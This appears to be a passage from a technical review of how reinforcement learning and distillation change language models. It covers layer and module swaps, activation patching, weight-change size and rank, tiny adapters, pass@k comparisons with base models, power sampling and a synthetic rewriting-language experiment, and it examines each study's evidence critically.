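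Their last argument is that output projections matter little for conversation. Qwen2.5-32B still answered an everyday request sensibly after they set these matrices to zero in layers 5 to 30. They did not test the hypothesis's prediction that the damaged model could no longer reason. Setting the value projections to zero left conversation similarly intact, which is unsurprising because either change makes attention add nothing to the residual stream.

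### Replacing output projections layer by layer

Song and colleagues swapped output projections between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version one layer at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K, which shows whether the projections' effect depends on depth.

Putting the distilled model's projections into the base model produced slight gains in some middle layers. The reverse swap lowered the distilled model's accuracy by up to 6 points in early and middle layers and had less effect in later ones. No single projection therefore accounted for much of the gain from distillation.

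The effects were larger when the researchers replaced layers cumulatively. The distilled model lost up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached the base model's level. The base model improved steadily as it received more of the distilled model's layers. Song and colleagues infer that early and middle layers matter most for transferring what the model learned through distillation.

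The order of replacement could produce part of this pattern. If replacement starts with the earliest layers, each later layer goes into a model that earlier replacements have already altered. Starting from the last layer, or replacing layers in random order, would test this. The sharp initial drop could also come from a mismatch between the two models' layers, since a disturbance in an early layer affects every layer after it.

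### Merging and freezing layers in vision-language models

Some of the most direct evidence about RL comes from models that read both images and text. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares checkpoints from before and after RL in three publicly available training recipes. Each recipe applies RL after supervised fine-tuning, so the results concern what RL adds to a fine-tuned model rather than a base model.

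In all three recipes, RL increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens, mainly in the middle and late layers. To test whether these layers were responsible for better performance, Li and colleagues divided each model into thirds and built every combination of early, middle and late layers from the two checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems without images.

| Thirds taken from the RL checkpoint | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
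|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 60% | 81% |
| Early | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| Middle | 80% | 56% | 86% |
| Late | 73% | 64% | 84% |
| Early and middle | 78% | 64% | 84% |
| Early and late | 73% | 72% | 88% |
| Middle and late | 81% | 61% | 85% |
| All | 78% | 62% | 88% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the combination of middle and late layers, the only one that beat the fine-tuned checkpoint in all three recipes, though by only 3, 1 and 4 points. In MMR1, transferring the early third of the layers alone added 19 points, far more than RL did. In OpenMMReasoner, RL brought no gain on this test, so there was nothing to transfer. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests tests of about 100 problems, where differences of a few points could easily be noise.

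A second measure counted a problem as solved only if the model answered correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. The combination of middle and late layers again improved in all three recipes, by 3 to 5 points. The combination of early and middle layers also improved in all three, by 2 to 8 points, although its late layers came from the checkpoint before RL. Neither test shows that the gains come specifically from the middle and late layers.

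The researchers then repeated OpenMMReasoner's RL training with one third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Text-only reasoning | Image and description | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26% | 21% | 46.5% | 18.4% | 37.0% |
| After RL | 34% | 29% | 48.1% | 14.1% | 37.8% |
| RL, early layers frozen | 36% | 31% | 48.2% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 38% | 29% | 46.5% | 15.5% | 35.7% |
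| RL, late layers frozen | 34% | 27% | 47.9% | 16.8% | 35.0% |

Li and colleagues' results contradict their claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements from RL. With those layers frozen, the model kept the whole 8-point gain in text-only reasoning and 6 of the 8 points gained on the image-and-description measure. It lost the small gain on MathVerse, but so did the models with early or middle layers frozen. The text-only score before RL was much lower than the 78% in the merging experiment, so the two experiments evidently used different questions or grading.

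The freezing results fit a different conclusion, that RL can achieve similar gains by changing different sets of layers. If so, freezing a region shows whether the model can learn without changing it, but not where the improvement occurs when nothing is frozen.

Training only one layer with RL would extend this test. Searches of recent preprints found no study that did this, so the freezing experiment is the closest available evidence. If training one layer recovered the whole gain, that would show that changing one layer is enough to produce it, but ordinary RL might still spread the improvement over many layers.

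### Exchanging activations during generation

In activation patching, researchers run both models on the same text and copy some activations from one into the other. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this method to compare Qwen3-8B before and after RL.

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which is not a base model and can already reason at length in its thinking mode. They trained it with GRPO in its non-thinking mode, where the prompt contains an empty section in place of the reasoning and the model answers more briefly. They suspected that RL was mainly reviving the behaviour of the thinking mode.

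They first identified a small part of the residual stream that differed between the two modes:

1. The original model wrote non-thinking responses to 128 training questions.
2. It then read each response twice, once after the thinking prompt and once after the non-thinking prompt.
3. At every layer, the researchers took the average difference between the two sets of activations, plus the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation.

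These eight directions define what they call the think subspace. During generation, they exchanged only the part of the activations that lay within it:

h_target ← h_target + Q Qᵀ (h_source − h_target)

Here h_target comes from the model writing the response, and h_source comes from the other model, which reads the same tokens. The columns of Q are the eight directions, so multiplying by Q Qᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. The researchers did this at every token position and in all layers except the last.

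RL raised accuracy on 90 AIME problems from 18.9% to 41.1%, a gain of 22.2 points. The table shows how much of this gain each exchange removed from the RL-trained model or transferred to the original model.

| Directions exchanged | Gain removed | Gain transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions in which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

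The controls show that the content of the subspace matters, not only its size. The evidence is stronger for removal than for transfer. Each condition had 180 responses, so the 25-point difference in transferred gain between the first two rows corresponds to only about ten correct answers. The researchers had also chosen the removal comparison as their main test before seeing the results.

This exchange covered 35 of the 36 layers at once, so it doesn't show at what depth the difference lies. Zhu and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time while the models read fixed responses. In the 8B model, one head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of RL's shift towards the thinking mode, and heads in layers 25 and 20 reproduced 26% and 17%. These shares can't be added together. In the 4B model, the top three heads were in layers 17 to 20 of 36, and in the 1.7B model they were in layers 16 to 20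 of 28.

The percentages for single heads measure a shift in activations, not accuracy. The researchers measured this shift at three quarters of the model's depth, so they could not detect the effect of later heads. All the top heads attended strongly to the empty reasoning section in the prompt, so they may belong to a switch between modes, which an ordinary base model would not have. When the researchers amplified the weight changes from RL, accuracy peaked at 72%, below the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode. This supports their view that RL mostly revived an existing mode. The same layers may not matter when RL starts from a base model.

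### An example of good controls

The best-controlled comparison of layers concerns bias cues, not reasoning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon correct answers after a user writes something like "I think the answer is B." In two training pipelines, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the final RL stage made such cues more effective. The paper compares the RL checkpoint with the one before it, which was trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

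In one experiment, each checkpoint used the other's attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones) in six middle layers and its own computation everywhere else. The swap moved the effect of the cue 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. It worked in both directions and both pipelines, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

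Gupta and colleagues also swapped random sets of layers as controls. They had decided in advance that the middle layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. In Tulu, the middle layers failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which contains a head that strongly influences the answer, moved the effect by 63% to 74%. The researchers reported the failure and ran new controls that excluded the layers already known to contain important heads. All 20 new random sets in each pipeline moved the effect by less than 30%.

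Without random sets as a control, the study would have attributed the effect to six middle layers and missed that a later layer could have a similar effect. None of the layer or module swaps on reasoning had this control. The study's task was also easier to control than a mathematics problem, because the effect appeared in a single answer letter rather than across thousands of tokens.

### Do the answers point to the same depth?

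| Study | Comparison | Layers or modules singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Ablation within each model | Layer 23 of 28 in Qwen; layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama |
| Shao and Wu | Base and distilled | Output projections at all depths |
| Song and colleagues | Base and distilled | Output projections in early and middle layers |
| Li and colleagues | Before and after RL, vision-language | Middle and late layers, though transfer and freezing don't confirm this |
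| Zhu and colleagues | Before and after RL, hybrid model | Heads in layers 18 to 25 of 36 |

The studies repeatedly implicate middle layers but do not agree on a particular depth. Even in the ablation results, the critical layers are about halfway through Llama but four fifths of the way through Qwen. The exchange experiments suggest that early and middle layers matter for distillation and, less clearly, that middle and later layers matter for RL. This could be a real difference between the training methods, but the studies also used different models, modules and tests.

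"Middle" can cover a third of the network or more, so a coarse search is likely to find some effect there.

A more decisive experiment would use an RL-trained model and the exact base model it came from. Researchers would copy each small group of layers from one model into the other, in both directions, measure accuracy on several hundred problems, and compare the results with those for random groups of layers of the same size. They would also need to check whether the hybrid models that fail still write coherent text, so that a mismatch between layers isn't mistaken for a loss of reasoning.

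## How small is the change in the weights, and does its size tell us anything?

Swapping whole layers or modules replaces millions of weights at once, including many that training barely changed. Researchers can instead subtract the base model's weights from the trained model's and study the difference. After RL this difference is often small. Some researchers take this as evidence that the base model could already reason, but whether that follows depends partly on what "small" means.

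### Four measures of size

For one weight matrix W, the change is

ΔW = W(trained) − W(base)

Its sparsity is the share of entries that are zero. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can push the matrix's output. Suppose ΔW has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). For an input (x₁, x₂), it adds

(x₁ + 2x₂) × (2, 1)

to the output. The input determines how far the output moves, but it always moves along (2, 1), so the rank is 1 even though no entry is zero. A change with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) is half zeros, but it can push the output in any direction and has rank 2. A change can therefore be sparse without having low rank, and the reverse.

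The third measure is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √10 ≈ 3.16 in the second example. The fourth is the number of values that training could adjust. A matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns has about 12.8 million entries, but 7,168 numbers are enough to specify a rank-1 change to all of them.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL, including some trained on preferences instead of checked answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, including 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

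Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This even spread does not support the idea that RL alters only a few layers.

In a further test, the researchers trained a 7B model with an RL algorithm called PRIME and found that about 20% of the weights had changed. They then repeated the run, training only those weights and freezing the rest. The second model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first, and 90.5% of its weights matched the first model's. That figure overstates the agreement between the runs, because the frozen weights, about 80% of the total, had to match. Only about half of the weights trained in the second run ended at the same value as in the first.

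Low numerical precision can also hide changes. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight by 0.00001, the stored value usually stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored differences up to 0.00001, which could hide real changes in very small weights.

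*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with a test that detects any change in the stored value. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, the apparent sparsity of RL largely disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which most of the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit storage. RL does move weights less than supervised fine-tuning, but many weights that look unchanged in the saved file probably received updates too small for its precision to record.

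Rounding doesn't explain why particular weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same distilled 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They then rearranged the internal coordinates of two layers in Qwen3-4B without altering what the layers computed, and repeated the RL training. In those two layers, the overlap with the original run fell to chance level.

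The rearranged model had the same abilities as the original, but RL changed different weights in it. Which weights change depends on how the model happens to arrange its computation, so a list of them is a poor guide to where an ability is located.

How much the weights change also depends on the training text. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, even though the training was supervised. Training on preference data unfamiliar to the model left only about 7% unchanged. Much of the contrast between RL and distillation may therefore come from whether a model is trained on its own text or on text from another source.

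### The strongest direction in the change

A matrix can have nearly full rank and still do most of its work in one direction, because rank counts weak directions as much as strong ones. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of RL's gain comes from the strongest direction:

1. Singular value decomposition splits each ΔW into rank-1 pieces, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from strongest to weakest. The vector v determines which inputs a piece responds to, u the direction in which it moves the output, and σ its strength.
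2. The researchers keep the first piece and discard the rest.
3. They multiply it by a factor α that restores the norm of the whole ΔW.
4. They add the result to the base model and test it.

For the change with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first piece has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and α is 3.16 / 3 ≈ 1.05. In a real RL update, the first piece had only 19.3% of the norm, so α is about 5. The test model therefore drops the rest of the update and also scales the first piece to about five times its trained strength. Accuracy rose steeply with the multiplier and peaked at about 0.7 of α, so the piece would probably recover less accuracy at its original strength.

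Cai and colleagues report that the rank-1 models kept 99.17% of the trained models' performance on average. This figure is the rank-1 models' accuracy divided by the trained models' accuracy, not the share of the gain from training that they recovered. By the same measure, a checkpoint of Qwen3-8B only 10% of the way through RL had 87% of the final performance on MATH-500 (70.25% against 80.95%). A ratio of 99% would still mean recovering more than 90% of the gain made after that checkpoint, so the main result still holds.

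The direction was also predictable. The researchers extrapolated the final update from the first 40% of one run, and the resulting model averaged 53.3% over six tests, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model and 46.3% for the starting checkpoint. With GRPO, the extrapolation fell about two points short of full training. Much of the later training apparently strengthens a direction established early in RL.

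One result suggests that this direction need not contain any mathematics. After RL on games of Kuhn poker, Qwen3-4B scored 77% on MATH-500, and so did its rank-1 version. The score had been 45% early in that run, but other groups measured higher scores for the same base model without any further training. So the poker training may mostly have fixed how the model responded to the prompt.

Updates from distillation and supervised fine-tuning behaved very differently:

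| Training method | Norm of update | Share in first piece | Score of rank-1 model, as share of trained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a stronger model's text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on the model's own text | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| Training on preference pairs (DPO) | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

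In the third row, the model writes the responses and a stronger model supplies the training signal. The scores are for MATH-500.

A score of 1.5% is far below what the base model achieves without any update, so the intervention broke the model. The rescaling is a likely cause, since it multiplies one direction of an already large update by about 8 for distillation and 13 for fine-tuning. But it can't be the only cause, because keeping the strongest 90% of the directions requires almost no rescaling, and the distilled model still reached only 23% of its full score. Differences in norm also partly reflect training settings. In the researchers' own runs, the learning rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for RL.

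Cai and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained models' responses. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it gave every token 50%. The base model's perplexity was about the same on the RL-trained model's responses as on its own, but markedly higher on the responses of distilled and fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that RL activates reasoning patterns that the base model already has.

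However, an average over a long response can hide a few important tokens that the base model was very unlikely to produce. Suppose a base model's perplexity on a 1,000-token response is 1.11. If ten of the tokens had a probability of 1% instead, perplexity would rise only to about 1.16, but the base model would be roughly 10¹⁹ times less likely to write the response.

### Training only a few numbers

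Researchers can also limit the change in advance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + AB

At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added a rank-1 adapter to each of the 448 attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so this was distillation into an already instruction-tuned model. Together, the adapters had fewer than 10 million weights, less than 0.03% of the number in the model.

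Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, using RL:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V hold the two strongest directions of the existing matrix W, and each P is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which rescale and mix those directions. Every matrix in the model can share the same numbers. The smallest version in the paper's main comparison of 7B models had 13 trained numbers.

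The recovery rates below are calculated from the scores in the two studies. "Six tests" refers to the average over GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and three other mathematics tests.

| Starting model and method | Numbers trained | Test | Before | After | Full training | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, distillation | under 10 million | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
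| Same | under 10 million | MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| Same | under 10 million | GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL | 13 | Six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
| Same | 196 | Six tests | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | 196 | Six tests | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
| Same | 392 | Six tests | 37.2% | 52.8% | 59.5% | 70% |
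| Same | 100,352 | Six tests | 37.2% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 80% |

The RL baselines are uncertain. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from the SimpleRL project, so the recovery rates compare results from different evaluations. SimpleRL studied base models, so the "before" scores listed for the instruction-tuned model may come from a different model.

The headline result also relies on a low baseline. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, but another comparison in the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%. From that baseline, the gain would be about 3 points instead of 15. Much of the improvement may come from the model adapting to a prompt or answer format, as with other low baselines on GSM8K.

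Results also depended on the model family. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning needed larger changes than RL. When the researchers used it to train the same 13 numbers, GSM8K accuracy reached 83%, compared with 91% for RL. They argue that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the right answer, and that the training does not separate these from the details that matter. A reward carries at most one bit of information per response, all of it about correctness.

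Ward and colleagues also removed parts of their adapter. The model still beat the starting model without the attention adapters, but without the MLP adapters it did badly on all three tests and fell below the starting model on one. These results are hard to reconcile with the proposal that reasoning ability is mainly in attention's output projections, although the adapters may not work the way full training does.

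### Does a small change mean the ability was already there?

The argument that mathematical ability comes from the base model is strongest for the smallest updates. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers holds 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to store a table of answers, a set of theorems or a method for solving equations, so any mathematics the model uses after such training must come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

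But a small change can have large effects, because the rest of the model supplies most of the computation. The 13 numbers alter every attention and MLP matrix, using directions that pretraining had already made important. The change is small only in the sense that it can be specified with a short description.

A small change can also combine existing parts into something new. A program that compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order can't sort a long list. Adding one instruction, to repeat this along the list until nothing moves, lets it sort. We therefore can't tell from a low count of changed parameters whether training combined existing parts into a new ability or switched on an ability the model already had.

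A small change that works also does not have to resemble the one that full training makes. The clearest evidence comes from distillation. Ward and colleagues recovered most of its gain with rank-1 adapters, but another study found that the strongest rank-1 piece of a full distillation update was useless on its own. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is indirect. Researchers could compare the two directly by extracting the rank-1 part of the fully trained 32B model's update and testing it alongside the adapter.

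Small updates miss part of the gain from full RL. On AIME 2024, full RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 13.3% to 40.0%, while training just 392 parameters raised it to 26.7%, half the gain. The difference is only four of the 30 problems. But if RL adds new abilities, they would most likely show up on hard problems like these, and an average dominated by easier tests could hide them.

A large change isn't good evidence of a new ability either, because distillation may move many weights just by teaching the model another model's phrasing. Researchers could test how much a model can learn through a given number of parameters by training the same small adapters on something the base model certainly doesn't know, such as an invented notation with its own rules. If training 13 parameters improved the model's mathematics but didn't teach it the notation, and full training did both, the case that the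 base model already had the mathematical ability would be much stronger.

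## Does training add abilities the base model did not have?

A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the RL-trained model solves, RL has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Results on standard mathematics tests mostly fit this pattern. But in controlled tasks, where researchers know what a model learned before RL, RL-trained models have found solutions that the starting model almost never finds.

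### Many attempts by the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models were the SimpleRL versions of Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama-3.1-8B, the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-32B, and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without solved examples.

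To estimate pass@k, they sampled n responses to each problem and counted the correct ones, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With one correct response out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

The RL-trained models led at k = 1 (one attempt per problem), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, RL's initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar pattern on AIME, where Qwen3-4B matched its RL-trained version at 256 attempts.

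Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH, and tested it as training progressed:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
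| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL nearly tripled pass@1 on Omni-MATH but lowered pass@256 by 5 points. On MATH-500, RL slightly raised pass@256 at first, but that score was already close to 100% and had little room to improve.

The starting models solved almost every problem that their RL-trained versions solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its SimpleRL version solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test, where a base model needed at most 64 attempts to solve each of the 29 problems whose answers RL had corrected.

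Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. Distillation differed: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested. They attribute this gap to new reasoning patterns learned from the stronger model. The result fits the low recovery rates for distilled models in the steering experiments. It also shows that pass@k at large k can detect an expansion of ability.

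### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once if it gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check whether correct answers came from guessing, Yue and colleagues read the responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems for the base model (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes in these samples, but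 the AIME sample is very small. Programming problems are much harder to solve by luck, because a program must pass every test, and the base models caught up with the RL-trained models on those too.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO version, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On this measure, the RL-trained model led at every K up to 1,024.

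The researchers used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning, and checked its reliability by hand. Because the judge is a distilled reasoning model, it may more readily accept reasoning in a familiar style, which would bias the measure in favour of the RL-trained model.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses contain correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The average GRPO advantages are then

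correct reasoning: (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.5

faulty reasoning: (0.10 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.4

Training therefore favours correct reasoning as long as correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But the argument starts from a model that already reasons correctly some of the time, so it explains why correct reasoning becomes more common but not where it first came from.

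### Longer training

RL might also need more time to find new solutions. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. They suspect that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a drop in pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite another study in which RL improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

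In the Omni-MATH runs, more training lowered pass@256. But those runs lasted 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems, so they didn't test long training on varied tasks and don't refute ProRL. Together, the studies suggest that losing coverage is common but not inevitable.

### Sharpening without training

If RL only makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling for this purpose. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

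P_α(response) = P(response)^α / sum of P^α over all possible responses

At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Higher values favour responses that were already likely. Lowering the temperature applies a similar formula to one token at a time, which gives different results. Suppose a response can begin with "Let", which has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation, or with "So", which has 60% and three equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives "Let" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "So" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, which makes "So" more likely. Power sampling squares the probabilities of complete responses instead, giving "Let" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "So" a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which makes "Let" more likely. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to a few very likely solutions.

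A program can't list all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps either the new version or the old one. The choice is partly random and favours the version with the higher P^α, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each.
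4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

They used α = 4 and compared the method with GRPO training on MATH problems:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
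| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. But low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, and power sampling closed 61% and 70% of the gap that remained. Power sampling beat GRPO by a large margin on HumanEval with Phi, but this is weak evidence about RL in general because that GRPO run made the model worse at programming. The two Qwen models have identical base scores on HumanEval and on GPQA-Diamond, which may be a copying error.

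Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. On MATH-500 it beat GRPO at every k above 1, and at large k it matched the base model. However, it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of this extra generation to rewriting text at random positions, even though power sampling mainly changes the response at a few clustered points where the base model is uncertain.

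Power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, so its gains are strong evidence for elicitation on these tests. The evidence is weaker for hard problems. Zhang and colleagues recovered much less of RL's gain this way on MATH-500, and the method did not consistently help on AIME. Likely responses aren't always correct, and RL uses information about correctness that power sampling lacks.

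### New shortcuts in an invented language

Researchers rarely know what an ordinary language model's pretraining text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an invented language. The language has 20 letters and rules for replacing a letter with a longer string, such as a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. The model learned from random chains in which each step applied one rule, either forwards (expansion) or backwards (contraction).

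In the RL task, the model received an expanded word, such as "ndiq", and had to contract it to its original letter. One solution is ndiq → qiq → qs → a. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format, so a solution with invalid steps could still earn it. The model had 256 tokens for its solution, enough to apply one rule at a time at difficulty 1. Each further level added one step beyond that limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. RL used levels 1 to 3, and the test also included levels 4 and 5.

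The pretrained model did poorly on the harder levels, even with many attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 problems. After RL, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

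Because the rules are known, the researchers could classify every step. Early in RL, successful solutions mostly applied one rule at a time. The model then began to use valid shortcuts that merged several steps, such as qiq → a. These became more common than single-rule contractions after about 12,500 training iterations. Later the model also learned to apply independent rules at once, as in ndiq → qs. By the end of training, most of the merged steps were ones it had used before, so it was no longer relying on finding them by chance each time.

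Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful responses, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many more invalid shortcuts. GRPO also learns from failures, and its pressure on any kind of step has the same sign as

share of successful responses containing it − share of failed responses containing it

Suppose two of four responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, including the one with the shortcut, so it makes the shortcut more likely.

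RL reliably produced shortcuts only if the pretraining text contained long runs of contractions. When the researchers broke up the runs but kept the overall share of contractions the same, few shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies weak ingredients that RL builds into complete procedures.

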